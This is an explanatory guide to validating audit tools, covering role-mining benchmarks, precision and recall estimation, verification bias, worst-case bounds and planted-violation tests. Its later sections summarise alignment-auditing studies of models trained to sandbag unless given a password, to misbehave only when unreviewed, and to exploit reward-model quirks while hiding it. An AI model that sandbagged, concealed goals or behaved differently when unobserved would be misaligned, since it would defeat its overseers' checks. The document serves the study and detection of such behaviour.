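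A validator who had used only one generator would have seen a clear winner and had no reason to doubt it. Molloy and colleagues considered both the tree-based and the two-layer data more realistic than the random data, but those two gave opposite rankings, so choosing a generator for its realism would not have settled which ranking to trust. One explanation they offer is that the tree-based generator creates more complicated roles than the permissions require, so the tools find simpler and very different ones.

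The tree-based results also cast doubt on a measure that researchers often use with real data in place of a comparison with known roles. They score a tool by how compactly its roles describe the permissions, for instance by adding up the roles, the links between them and any permissions left outside them. HierarchicalMiner had the lowest, and therefore best, average total of the six tools compared on the tree-based data (2,359, against 3,740 for HPr), but it was among the worst at recovering the roles that had produced the data.

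Frank and colleagues tested how much results depend on the model that generates the data. They generated data from two models, a flexible one that allows users several roles and a stricter one that allows only one. The flexible model did about as well as the stricter one on the stricter model's data, but the stricter model did worse on the flexible model's data when noise was moderate. Good results on data that a tool was not designed for are more reassuring than good results on data that fit its assumptions, although the same researchers designed both models here.

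### Finding inserted errors

A tool that recovers roles well is not necessarily good at finding mistakes. Molloy tested this in his thesis by inserting errors into tables whose correct contents he knew, much as a validator can plant violations for an AI auditor to find. He wrongly granted about five permissions for every one he wrongly removed, reasoning that people soon notice when they are denied access but seldom notice when they have too much. He also concentrated the errors on certain users and permissions instead of spreading them evenly.

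One of the best methods was singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a table into patterns ordered by strength. Molloy rebuilt each corrupted table from its strongest patterns alone. Where the rebuilt table differed from the corrupted one, the method had in effect flagged an error and corrected it.

| Type of data | Errors inserted | Average errors after correction |
|---|---|---|
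| University template | 236 | 54.5 |
| Two-layer | 888 | 8.8 |
| Random | 687 | 11.8 |
| Tree-based | 236 | 26.2 |

The last column includes correct entries that the method changed by mistake. The remaining errors range from 1% of the number inserted on the two-layer data to 23% on the university data, so the type of data matters here too.

The flexible model from Frank and colleagues did much worse on the random data, where it increased the number of errors from 687 to 818. That comparison is not entirely fair, because Molloy limited the model to two roles per user to keep its running time manageable.

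Molloy supplied every method with the number of errors, which no real auditor would know, and this number determined how many patterns to keep. On the tree-based data, singular value decomposition removed at least 182 of the 198 wrongly granted permissions and no more than about 11 correct ones. If each removal counts as a flag, its precision was about 95% and its recall at least 92%.

Molloy also tried a common rule of thumb that does not require knowing the number of errors. With this rule, the technique removed all 194 wrongly granted permissions from a similarly corrupted tree-based table, but also about 3,350 correct ones, so recall was 100% and precision about 5%. This was a harsh test, because Molloy had proposed the rule for separating permissions that suit roles from exceptions, not specifically for finding errors. Even so, the technique went from excellent to almost useless without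 the number of errors, which nobody would know in practice.

### Predicting the permissions of people the tool has not seen

The errors in real permission tables are not labeled, so Frank and colleagues tested whether the roles a tool infers from some users also fit others. They set aside a random 20% of users and had each tool infer roles from the remaining 80%. For each set-aside user, they found the most similar user among the 80%, copied that person's roles and worked out which permissions those roles would grant. The error is the share of table entries predicted wrongly. They repeated the test five times with different random splits.

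Suppose Dev is one of the users set aside. His nearest neighbours are Eli and Fay, so he is predicted to have access to the source code and build server but not to the ledger or payroll. Three of the four entries are right, so the error for Dev is 25%.

Frank and colleagues compared five tools on data from a large enterprise and on six public datasets. Their flexible model had the lowest error on the enterprise data and came fairly close to the best result on the public datasets, while each of the other tools did badly on at least one. A low error can be misleading because most people lack most permissions, so even a program that predicts no permissions for anyone can have a low error. That program's error on five of the public datasets can be calculated from counts that Molloy and colleagues published.

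| Dataset | Best tool's error | Worst tool's error | Error if nobody has any permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Americas | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| EMEA | 7.3% | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Firewall 1 | 4.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| Firewall 2 | 3.4% | 19.9% | 19.0% |

Predicting nothing on the Americas data gives an error of only about 2%, so an error of 1% is less impressive than it sounds. On the EMEA data, which cover just 35 users, no tool beat that baseline. The best tools clearly found real structure in the two firewall datasets, while the worst found none that carried over to new users.

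Testing on held-out data is a good way to find patterns that a tool has only memorised. Molloy calculated how much each fact about an employee reduced the uncertainty about that person's permissions. Last name reduced it more than manager, department or job title did, because most last names belonged to only one or two people. But when he hid 20% of the permissions table and tried to predict it, knowing last names reduced the error by only 8.5%, compared with 25.4% for departments.

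But prediction tests whether a tool has found the regularities in a table, whereas a flag marks a departure from them. If the tool predicts that Dev has no payroll access and the table shows that he does, the prediction counts as an error whether his access is a mistake or an approved exception. If it is a mistake, the tool scores lower for predicting the correct entry. If all the engineers had payroll access by mistake, the tool would score higher for predicting that Dev had it too. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect role miner would make errors on noisy data, and they use the test only to compare tools with one another.

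Molloy's results on real data have the same limitation, because he did not know which entries in the three tables were wrong. He instead measured how well four methods could tell granted permissions from ungranted ones among the hidden entries. They scored between 0.95 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The permissions in those tables were therefore highly regular, but the scores do not measure how many of the irregular ones were mistakes.

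### Asking the owners

The most direct evidence comes from people with authority over the permissions. In *Baaz*, Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg describe a tool they deployed at Microsoft Research India in August 2009 to monitor a file server holding confidential documents. Its main method, group mapping, compares the people who can open a folder with existing groups, such as email lists. If most of the people with access make up one or more groups and a minority belong to none of those groups, the tool flags the minority as having too much access. If most members of a group can open the folder and a few cannot, it flags those few as having too little.

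Administrators and folder owners judged each flag to be valid, invalid or an intentional exception, such as when someone had just changed jobs and still needed old files for the handover. Das and colleagues then repeated this on one-off copies of two other sets of permissions.

| Permissions examined | Groups used for comparison | Flags | Valid | Exceptions | Invalid | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
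| File server | 237 email lists | 19 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| Internal web pages | 3,385 email lists | 16 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 44% |
| Membership of email lists | 11 management groups | 51 | 12 | 5 | 34 | 24% |

Precision fell from 95% to 24% although the method stayed the same. Das and colleagues attribute the many invalid flags in the last row to the management groups, each consisting of a manager and the people who report to that manager. Because these groups were few and rigid, many legitimate memberships looked odd. A large collection of email lists produces fewer false flags but makes real mistakes easier to miss, because some list is likely to match almost any set of people. The 44% for the web pages may overstate that tool's overall precision, since the administrator reviewed only the flags the tool ranked as most likely to be valid.

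To estimate recall on the file server, Das and colleagues looked for mistakes without relying on the tool's flags. They examined every folder in the top three levels and, below that, only folders whose permissions differed from those of the folder above. This reduced the number of folders to check from 105,682 to 276. They asked each folder's owner whether anyone should lose or gain access. The check took two days, whereas judging the flags had taken about an hour.

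It turned up five mistakes that the tool had missed. The tool had therefore found 18 of 23, a recall of 78%. Recall was 71% for excessive access (10 of 14) and 89% for missing access (8 of 9). Das and colleagues count only three of the five as misses, because the other two involved a private email list that the tool had no permission to read. Excluding those two raises recall to 86%. The 78% figure is more useful to an organisation deciding whether to rely on the tool, because the private list was part of the system the tool had to monitor.

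In the other three cases, no group matched the people with access, and the mistake involved two of three people. The tool flags only minorities, so it could not flag these two. A similar tool would probably miss wrong permissions in other small groups too.

Even 78% recall may be too high. Das and colleagues do not claim that their check found every mistake, and owners can overlook the same things when answering questions as when setting permissions. After reading a report from the tool, one administrator commented, "I didn't even know these folks had access!" If the owners had overlooked five more mistakes that the tool also missed, recall would be 64%.

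An owner's misconception can also affect both precision and recall. Suppose an owner wrongly believes that a colleague still needs a folder. If the tool flags the colleague's access, the owner marks the flag invalid, and measured precision is too low. If the tool does not flag it, the owner does not report a missed mistake, and measured recall is too high.

### Flags that repeat what is already known

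The tool also had a fallback method, object clustering, which looks for users whose access differs slightly from that of a larger set of users. On the file server it raised 20 flags, of which seven were valid. Group mapping had already found all seven, so adding the two methods' valid flags would give 25 when there were only 18 different mistakes.

Bauer, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Access-Control Misconfigurations*, found a less obvious kind of repetition. They studied tools that use records of who has opened what to find people who lack access they should have. If people who enter the laboratory usually enter the storeroom too, the tool predicts that a laboratory user who has never opened the storeroom should have access to it. An administrator can then grant the access before the user is locked out.

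Earlier evaluations counted a prediction as a success if it agreed with the intended policy. But a correct prediction does not always reveal a mistake, because the laboratory user may already have access to the storeroom and never have gone there. The organisation could often have used its own records to work out that the user had access, without a prediction. For instance, the user may have entered the laboratory as a member of a group that is also allowed into the storeroom.

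Bauer and colleagues measured the difference with data from an office building where 38 people used 35 resources over about three years. The records showed why the system had allowed each entry, so the researchers could work out what other access a person must already have. To find out what access people ought to have, they asked users which permissions they had granted or would be willing to grant. They then calculated two measures:

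accuracy = helpful predictions ÷ (helpful predictions + incorrect predictions)

benefit = helpful predictions ÷ all intended permissions

Accuracy corresponds to precision. Benefit resembles recall, but it can never reach 100% because a tool has to observe some access before it can predict more. The highest benefit of any version of the tools fell from 86.8% under the old scoring to 59.6% once redundant predictions no longer counted as helpful. At one typical setting, accuracy and benefit both fell sharply.

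| Treatment of redundant predictions | Accuracy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as helpful | 79.1% | 39.5% |
| Removed before scoring | 46.1% | 25.8% |
| Removed, with known access also supplied to the tool | 59.5% | 37.3% |

Accuracy fell because the tool's highest-confidence predictions were often redundant, and the remaining ones were harder. The last row shows that much of this loss was avoidable. When the researchers gave the tool the group memberships and other access they could deduce from the records, it stopped predicting known facts and had more information for making new predictions. Bauer and colleagues reached the same general conclusions with 30 invented datasets, which mattered because many permissions in the office data were for places open to everyone.

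The same correction could change the invented auditor's results considerably. Suppose staff already know about 150 of the 400 violations that it correctly flags. Its precision is still 33%, because all 400 flags are still right. But if the organisation removes the known violations before anyone reads the flags, 1,050 flags remain and only 250 of them, or 24%, are right. A validator can report both how often the auditor is right and how often the flags people read reveal a violation that staff didn't know about.

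### What carries over to AI auditors

Frank and colleagues' point about errors and exceptions applies to a tool that sees only the table of permissions, but an AI auditor may also be able to read approval records. A validator can measure how much the records help by running the auditor with and without them and comparing how many intended exceptions it flags.

Tests of AI auditors depend just as much on invented data. If a validator writes all the test violations in the same way, an auditor may do well because those violations happen to suit it, as HierarchicalMiner did on the two-layer data. At least one other set of violations should follow different assumptions, preferably from someone who did not help build the auditor. The validator should also withhold the number of violations from the auditor, since Molloy's results suggest that knowing it can make a poor detector look excellent.

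Held-out prediction works for permissions because every user has an entry in the same columns. It is harder to apply to transcripts and computer programs, which have no such common layout. Even when an auditor can predict the next step in a transcript, an unusual step is not necessarily a violation.

Checking flags against owners' verdicts works for other tools only where someone has the authority to settle the matter. If the owner of the payroll database decides that Dev may keep his access, that decision authorises Dev, so the owner's answer is correct partly because the owner gave it. Nobody can make a security vulnerability harmless or a false scientific claim true by approving it. The 95% precision on the file server therefore comes from a setting where the right people could answer the question and took about an hour to judge 39 flags.

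## Estimating precision when only some flags can be checked

Das and colleagues had every flag on their file server judged, but few validators can do this. In the invented example, the validator doesn't have time to check all 1,200 flags, and some of them can't be checked at all. Checking a random sample makes up for the lack of time, but the flags that nobody can check still leave a range of possible values for precision, which a larger sample would not narrow.

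### Drawing the sample and hiding the flags

The validator first freezes the list of flags, all from one version of the auditor and one set of records. If staff keep repairing flagged records during the validation, the obvious violations disappear first, and the remaining flags make the auditor look less precise than it is.

The validator then sorts the listed flags into groups, called strata, by type or by the auditor's confidence score, and draws a random sample from each. Flags that analysts have already closed in their daily work can't replace these samples, because the analysts did not choose them at random.

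An overall precision estimate also has to weight each stratum by its share of all flags. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used word patterns in eight categories to flag users' abuse of chatbots, and had an AI model judge up to 80 flags per category. Precision ranged from 82.4% for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions to 1.3% for identity hate. Pooling all 551 verdicts gives 37.6%, but that figure depends on how many flags the researchers sampled from each category. Weighting each category by its total number of flags gives 39.5%. The gap is small here but could be large if most of the flags but few of the verdicts came from one category.

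Reviewers who know that the auditor flagged every record they see will expect violations. The validator can prevent this by mixing in unflagged records from the same systems, removing the auditor's comments and shuffling the records. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), which used a classifier to label chatbot responses, the person checking the labels saw neither the classifier's output nor the chatbot's name.

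If the validator draws the unflagged records at random, it can also use them to estimate how often reviewers report violations that aren't there. Violations are rare among unflagged records, so if reviewers report them in 9 of 150, most of the nine are probably reviewer mistakes. Blind reviewers may miss subtle violations, so the validator can also show them the auditor's evidence afterward and record a second verdict, but should decide beforehand which verdict counts.

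The verdict "unresolved" also applies when reviewers see too little of the record. In 73 of the 551 cases that Zeng and colleagues sampled, the words that triggered the flag came after the first 600 characters, which were all the AI judge could see. Excluding those cases raises the pooled precision from 37.6% to 40.0%.

### The margin of error

Suppose reviewers can check 900 of the invented auditor's 1,200 flags. The other 300 concern permissions whose approval records no longer exist. The reviewers check a random 150 of the 900 and find 45 correct, or 30%.

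A different sample of 150 would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share p in a sample of n, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 150, the interval is 23.2% to 37.8%. If the validator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision of the 900 flags.

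A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here, but it fails when nearly all the flags are right or nearly all are wrong. If all 20 sampled flags were correct, it would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would be 84% to 100%.

Both formulas assume that each check provides separate information. If eight sampled flags come from the same badly designed role, reviewers learn little more from checking all eight than from checking one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data, where the same text sometimes appeared more than once in the sample.

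### Using the auditor's confidence

Many auditors can attach a confidence score to each flag, but these scores are often poor estimates of the probability that the flag is right. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had AI models answer multiple-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be correct. On a test that included images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by 10 percentage points for one of the best calibrated and almost 60 for the worst.

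The scores can still be useful for dividing flags into strata. They determine only which stratum a flag belongs to, and random checks within each stratum are used to estimate its precision. In the invented example, the 150 checks might have come from two strata.

| Auditor's confidence | Checkable flags | Checked | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Low | 600 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
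| Total | 900 | 150 | 45 | 30% |

The estimate is still 30%, but the sample can no longer contain too many high-confidence flags by chance. The margin of error shrinks from about 7.3 to 6.5 percentage points. Reaching 6.5 points would otherwise take about 190 checks.

Stratifying can also make an estimate worse if the checks are poorly divided among the strata. Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.5% of 8,000 questions correctly, with the answers stratified by confidence. With 200 checks per audit, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each stratum's share of the checks matched its share of the answers, and 4.56 points when every stratum received the same number of checks. A random sample without strata would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. The equal split did worse because most answers fell into a few strata and it used too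 many checks on the others.

In theory, the best plan checks more flags in strata that are large and closer to an even mix of correct and incorrect flags. This plan reduced the typical error only to 2.41 points, and it requires knowing each stratum's accuracy in advance. A validator can approximate it by first checking about ten flags per stratum, then using the results to allocate the remaining checks. The final calculation must treat the two rounds separately, because the early results determined the later sample sizes. Proportional sampling is usually good enough, since the gain from this plan is so small.

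Some validators instead check mainly the cases where the tool was least confident. The checker in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* reviewed about 1,440 of 9,600 responses, prioritizing those where the classifier's confidence was below 0.70, and agreed with the classifier on 97.2%. This is a sensible way to find labels that need correcting, but 97.2% is not an estimate for the other responses, where the classifier may have made confident mistakes. A validator can check low-confidence flags more often and still get a fair estimate if every flag has a known chance of selection and is weighted accordingly, so that a checked flag with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten flags.

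### Verification bias

Medical researchers have studied the errors that arise when the cases to check are not chosen at random. Doctors often give the reference test mainly to patients whose first test was positive, which distorts estimates of the first test's accuracy. Statisticians call this verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

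*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Expected cancers if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy and only a tenth of those with normal scans did, so most of the cancers the scan missed were not counted. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed correcting for this by applying the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each row to everyone in that row, which gives the last column. Sensitivity is then 67 of 117, or 57%. *Statistical methods for evaluating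 the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports that, in real data on a needle test for breast cancer, the same correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

Precision is 67% (50 of 75) both before and after the correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that this holds when the decision to check depends only on the test result. It doesn't hold if doctors also consider other information about the patient, and people who choose which of an auditor's flags to check nearly always consider more than the flag itself.

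For example, staff might check 200 of the 300 high-confidence flags and only 100 of the 600 low-confidence ones. At the precisions in the earlier table, they would find 120 and 15 correct flags, so 45% of the flags they checked would be right. Applying Begg and Greenes's method to the two strata gives the correct answer:

(300 × 0.60 + 600 × 0.15) ÷ 900 = 30%

The correction becomes unstable when it relies on a few checks in a large group. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a study of a cervical cancer test in which the corrected sensitivity was 100%, but one missed case among the women who had the reference test would have reduced it to 70%. Likewise, if staff had checked only five of the 600 low-confidence flags, changing one verdict would have moved the estimate for all 900 flags by 13 percentage points.

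It also needs an assumption that statisticians call "missing at random", which means that among flags with the same recorded characteristics, those that were checked are right as often as those that were not. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) discusses the same assumption for bail decisions. A court learns whether defendants would offend before trial only if it releases them. If judges base their decisions partly on something that the files do not record, released defendants may differ from detained ones with identical files. Similarly, staff who skip flags that "look silly" are using information that the confidence score may not capture.

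De Groot and colleagues point out that this assumption cannot be tested with the available data, because the test requires the missing information. They recommend recording as much as possible about why people checked some cases and not others. But Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that recording more characteristics does not in general make the assumption more credible, and can even make it false where it was true before.

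Drawing the sample at random avoids this dispute for the 900 checkable flags, because chance alone decides which ones reviewers see. Precision is harder to estimate for the 300 uncheckable flags, because reviewers have checked none of them and so have no measured rate for that group.

### Worst-case bounds

Overall precision is a weighted average of the two groups:

precision = 0.75 × (share right among the 900) + 0.25 × (share right among the 300)

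Checkable flags make up 75% of the total, so if exactly 30% of them are correct, they contribute 22.5 percentage points to overall precision. Anywhere from 0% to 100% of the uncheckable flags could be correct, so overall precision lies between 22.5% and 47.5%. The econometrician Charles Manski popularised bounds of this kind. The gap between them equals the share of flags that reviewers can't check, here 25%, so it would stay the same even if reviewers checked all 900 of the others.

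The 750 checkable flags outside the sample do not widen the bounds. Choi and colleagues distinguish between what the verdicts show and what random sampling adds. Alone, the 45 correct and 105 incorrect flags show only that between 45 and 1,095 of the 1,200 are correct, or 4% to 91%. Random sampling makes it reasonable to treat the other 750 checkable flags as similar to the 150 in the sample, within the margin of error.

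Using the ends of the Wilson interval instead of exactly 30% widens the final range for precision to between 17% and 53%. This is slightly too cautious, because the true value cannot be near both ends of the interval at once. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) uses a method that allows for this, which gives about 18% to 52% here.

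Leaving the uncheckable flags out of the count assumes that 30% of them are right too, which is seldom justified. For example, an approval record may be missing because nobody approved the access, which makes the flag more likely to be right, or because the approval is old and informal, which makes the flag more likely to be wrong.

Anthropic extrapolated from checked findings in this way in its May 2026 update on software vulnerabilities. Its model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed that rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied this share to all 6,202 findings and calculated that they would include nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Without an assumption about the 4,450 unassessed findings, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

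Anthropic did not say that it selected findings for review at random. It said it had sent 1,129 findings of all severities, without further assessment, directly to maintainers who had asked for them, so the findings that reviewers assessed were not a purely random sample. The same calculation puts the share of findings that were real, at any severity, between 26% and 97%. The low end is implausible because reviewers had confirmed 94% of a much larger set of candidates by November, but that figure does not show how many were serious.

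When very few flags are checked, the bounds are almost uninformative. Dominitz and Manski calculate them for a May 2024 election poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. His support among everyone the pollsters tried to reach could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

A validator who knows something about the uncheckable flags can rule out part of the range. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) study assumptions about the direction of the difference between checkable and uncheckable flags, for example that uncheckable flags are right at least as often. Dominitz and Manski discuss limits on the size of that difference. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where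 only some of the missing outcomes are missing for a reason related to their values. In the invented example, a disk failure might have destroyed the approval records for 200 of the 300 flags regardless of their content. If so, only the other 100 need worst-case treatment.

| Assumption about the 300 uncheckable flags | Overall precision |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% to 47.5% |
| Right at least as often as checkable flags | 30% to 47.5% |
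| Right no more often than checkable flags | 22.5% to 30% |
| Within 10 percentage points of checkable flags | 27.5% to 32.5% |
| 200 are like checkable flags, and 100 could be anything | 27.5% to 35.8% |
| Right exactly as often as checkable flags | 30% |

These ranges treat the 30% as exact. True precision in the invented example is 33.3%. If 270 of the 400 correct flags are checkable, the other 130 make up 43% of the uncheckable flags. Three of the assumptions in the table therefore exclude the true value, including the one that gives a single figure. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a general trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

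Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson also consider instrumental variables, which affect whether an outcome is observed but not the outcome itself. Suppose the disk failure destroyed most approval records from April but few from March, and a flag's month is unrelated to whether it is right. If reviewers can check 95% of the March flags, the bounds on precision for March are five percentage points wide, and they apply to April too.

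A validator can also ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. Coppock and colleagues do this by gradually increasing the share of missing cases they treat as worst cases. If the organisation needs precision of at least 25%, and the 30% is exact, the auditor meets that standard unless more than two-thirds of the uncheckable flags need to be treated this way and all of those are wrong.

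If reviewers record how long each check takes, they can get a hint of whether uncheckable flags are right more or less often than checkable ones. For example, if the flags that take longest to check are right more often than the rest, the uncheckable ones may be too. This is weak evidence, because a flag that can't be checked because no records survive may be a different kind of flag from one that is just slow to check.

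### Paying for a few costly checks

Better evidence comes from checking some of the 300 at great expense, for instance by restoring old backups and tracing former managers. Statisticians call this double sampling. Jerzy Neyman proposed the idea in 1938, and in 1946 Hansen and Hurwitz applied it to surveys in which some people did not answer a mailed questionnaire. Interviewers visited a random sample of those people, whose answers were used to estimate those of the rest.

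Coppock and colleagues extend the method to cases where even the extra effort sometimes fails. Suppose investigators pick 30 of the 300 flags at random, find 10 right and 14 wrong, and cannot settle 6. Between 10 and 16 of the 30 are right, or 33% to 53%. If those shares hold for all 300, overall precision is between 30.8% and 35.8%. The range shrinks from 25 percentage points to 5. With sampling error included, the range is about 25% to 42%, compared with 18% to 52% before.

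The investigators must choose the 30 at random, because the easiest cases to pursue may again be unusual. The sample is also too small to show that uncheckable flags are right as often as checkable ones. Of the flags the investigators settled, 42% were right, compared with 30% of the checkable ones, and chance could easily explain that difference. The narrower bounds hold even if the two rates differ.

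These estimates depend on the more laborious check giving the same verdict as an ordinary check would have, had one been possible. Asking a former manager who approves everything in hindsight is a different reference standard from finding a written approval. De Groot and colleagues describe this problem in a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were meant to have an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result had only a follow-up phone call. When they estimated what X-rays alone would have shown, the test's reliability at ruling out fractures was lower than the study had reported and below the desired 97%. They advise reporting results separately for each reference standard.

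AI verdicts may be a cheaper supplement to human checks, but they also contain errors, which the validator must measure. Hansen and Hurwitz worked out how to divide a budget between ordinary and costly checks. In the invented example, one more costly check would reduce the sampling variance about three times as much as one more ordinary check, so the costly check is the better use of money if it costs less than about three times as much.

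## Estimating recall with planted violations

A validator can estimate how many violations the auditor misses by planting known violations among the records and counting how many it flags. A sample of flags, however large, cannot provide this estimate. If the auditor flags 42 of 50 planted violations, its recall on them is 84%. The method works even for violations that no expert could confirm by looking, because the validator already knows they are there.

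Software engineers call this error seeding. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s as a way to estimate how many bugs a program contains. Someone adds bugs on purpose, and testers who don't know where they are search for bugs of every kind. If the testers find the same share of real bugs as of seeded ones, then

real bugs in total = real bugs found × (seeded bugs ÷ seeded bugs found)

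The invented auditor correctly flags 400 real violations. If it also flags 42 of 50 planted ones, the formula gives 400 × 50 ÷ 42, or about 476 real violations. The true number is 500. The estimate is too low because this auditor finds planted violations slightly more easily than real ones.

Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, using software called threat image projection. It adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns that the threat was fake only after deciding what to do about the bag. This lets the airport measure how many threats its screeners detect during ordinary work, which it couldn't do with real bombs because they are far too rare.

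A tool can look useful on real records while missing most errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data that a researcher had copied from ten documents for a literature review. The model described the data as accurate and suggested 53 small changes, 12 of which the researcher thought might add value. The team then planted errors in the data, such as wrong dates, swapped columns and random sentences. The model detected 2 of 39, a recall of 5% that the team could not have estimated from the 53 suggestions. The test took place in late 2024, and current models are far stronger.

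### Building the test

The validator starts by listing the types of violation that the auditor is supposed to find. For access permissions, the list might include access left over from an old job, access that nobody approved, and pairs of permissions that let one person both create and pay an invoice. Past incidents and the people who run the system are better sources for the list than the auditor's developers, who have probably built the tool to find the types they would name.

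For each type, the validator builds planted violations and matched clean cases that are the same except for the violation. For example, a planted violation might be an engineer who has payroll access without approval, and the matched clean case would be a similar engineer with the same access and a valid approval. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built pairs of this kind from whole AI models. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out a danger the user had mentioned, only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Five control models were trained on the same instructions and questions, but to answer well every time.

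The validator has to confirm that a planted violation works before using it, because a planted bug that never causes a fault would count as a miss if the auditor didn't flag it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, unless the prompt contained a password. They required each of these models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that the model was concealing an ability it had.

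Planted violations can also carry traces that reveal they were planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of AI models with planted behaviours. After answering, some of these models sometimes also wrote the user's next message, which was unintended. They did this because about 11% of the examples in the data for one training method mistakenly ended with a user's message instead of the model's answer. An auditor could have learned to recognise the altered models by these extra messages without discovering the planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. A validator can look for such traces by asking someone who knows nothing about the violations to separate the planted records from real ones. If that person does better than chance, the auditor might too.

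The validator then mixes the planted records with the real ones, preferably at the point where records first enter the organisation's systems. Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access left out a set of transcripts. Planted transcripts could have revealed the omission if they had been scattered through the full archive, but not if they had been fed straight to the scanner. If planting a violation would do real damage, for example by giving the wrong engineer access to the payroll database, the validator can use a copy of the records instead. Any estimate of precision must exclude flags on planted records.

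### Clean controls and naming the right fault

An auditor that criticises everything will flag every planted violation. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six language models some valid claims and some that rested on impossible statistics. One of the impossible claims, from a study of 2,400 people, had a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, more than 50 times too narrow for that sample size. When asked to review the statistics, all six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. If any criticism had counted as a detection, each model would have had perfect recall.

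Pradhan and Goley instead counted the reviews that named the specific flaw. By that count, the results varied widely across flaws and, for one flaw, across models too.

| Planted flaw | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval too narrow | 95% | 100% |
| Correlation too high to be plausible | 20% | 97% |
| p-value smaller than the test could produce | 0% | 23% |

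Detection also depended on how the models encountered the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the narrow interval every time it reviewed the claim alone. When the claim appeared in a workplace chat with three other sources and the model had to estimate a figure from all four, it questioned the statistic in only 15% of its written reasoning. A validator who gives the auditor one suspicious record at a time may therefore measure higher recall than the auditor achieves in daily use.

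Kane and colleagues show another way a test without controls can mislead. They tried ten known methods of getting a model to reveal a hidden behaviour, and an AI judge found the behaviour in some of the responses. But the judge found it about as often in responses from the unaltered control models, so the methods were producing bad answers from any model instead of exposing the altered ones.

Clean controls cannot replace a sample of real flags. If the auditor raises no false flags on 50 clean cases, its true false-flag rate could still be almost 6%, which would mean nearly 5,800 false flags in the invented organisation. A few dozen controls can expose an auditor that flags everything, but they can't distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9%, and precision depends heavily on that difference when violations are rare.

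### Results from alignment auditing

Researchers have used planted violations most extensively in alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit supposed quirks of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models are programs that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, and one supposed quirk was that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four teams of people then investigated the language model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective.

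Three successes in four attempts is too small a sample to estimate recall, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh as often as the validator likes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that won the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

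Anthropic tested two other agents on planted behaviours. One builds tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other has hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

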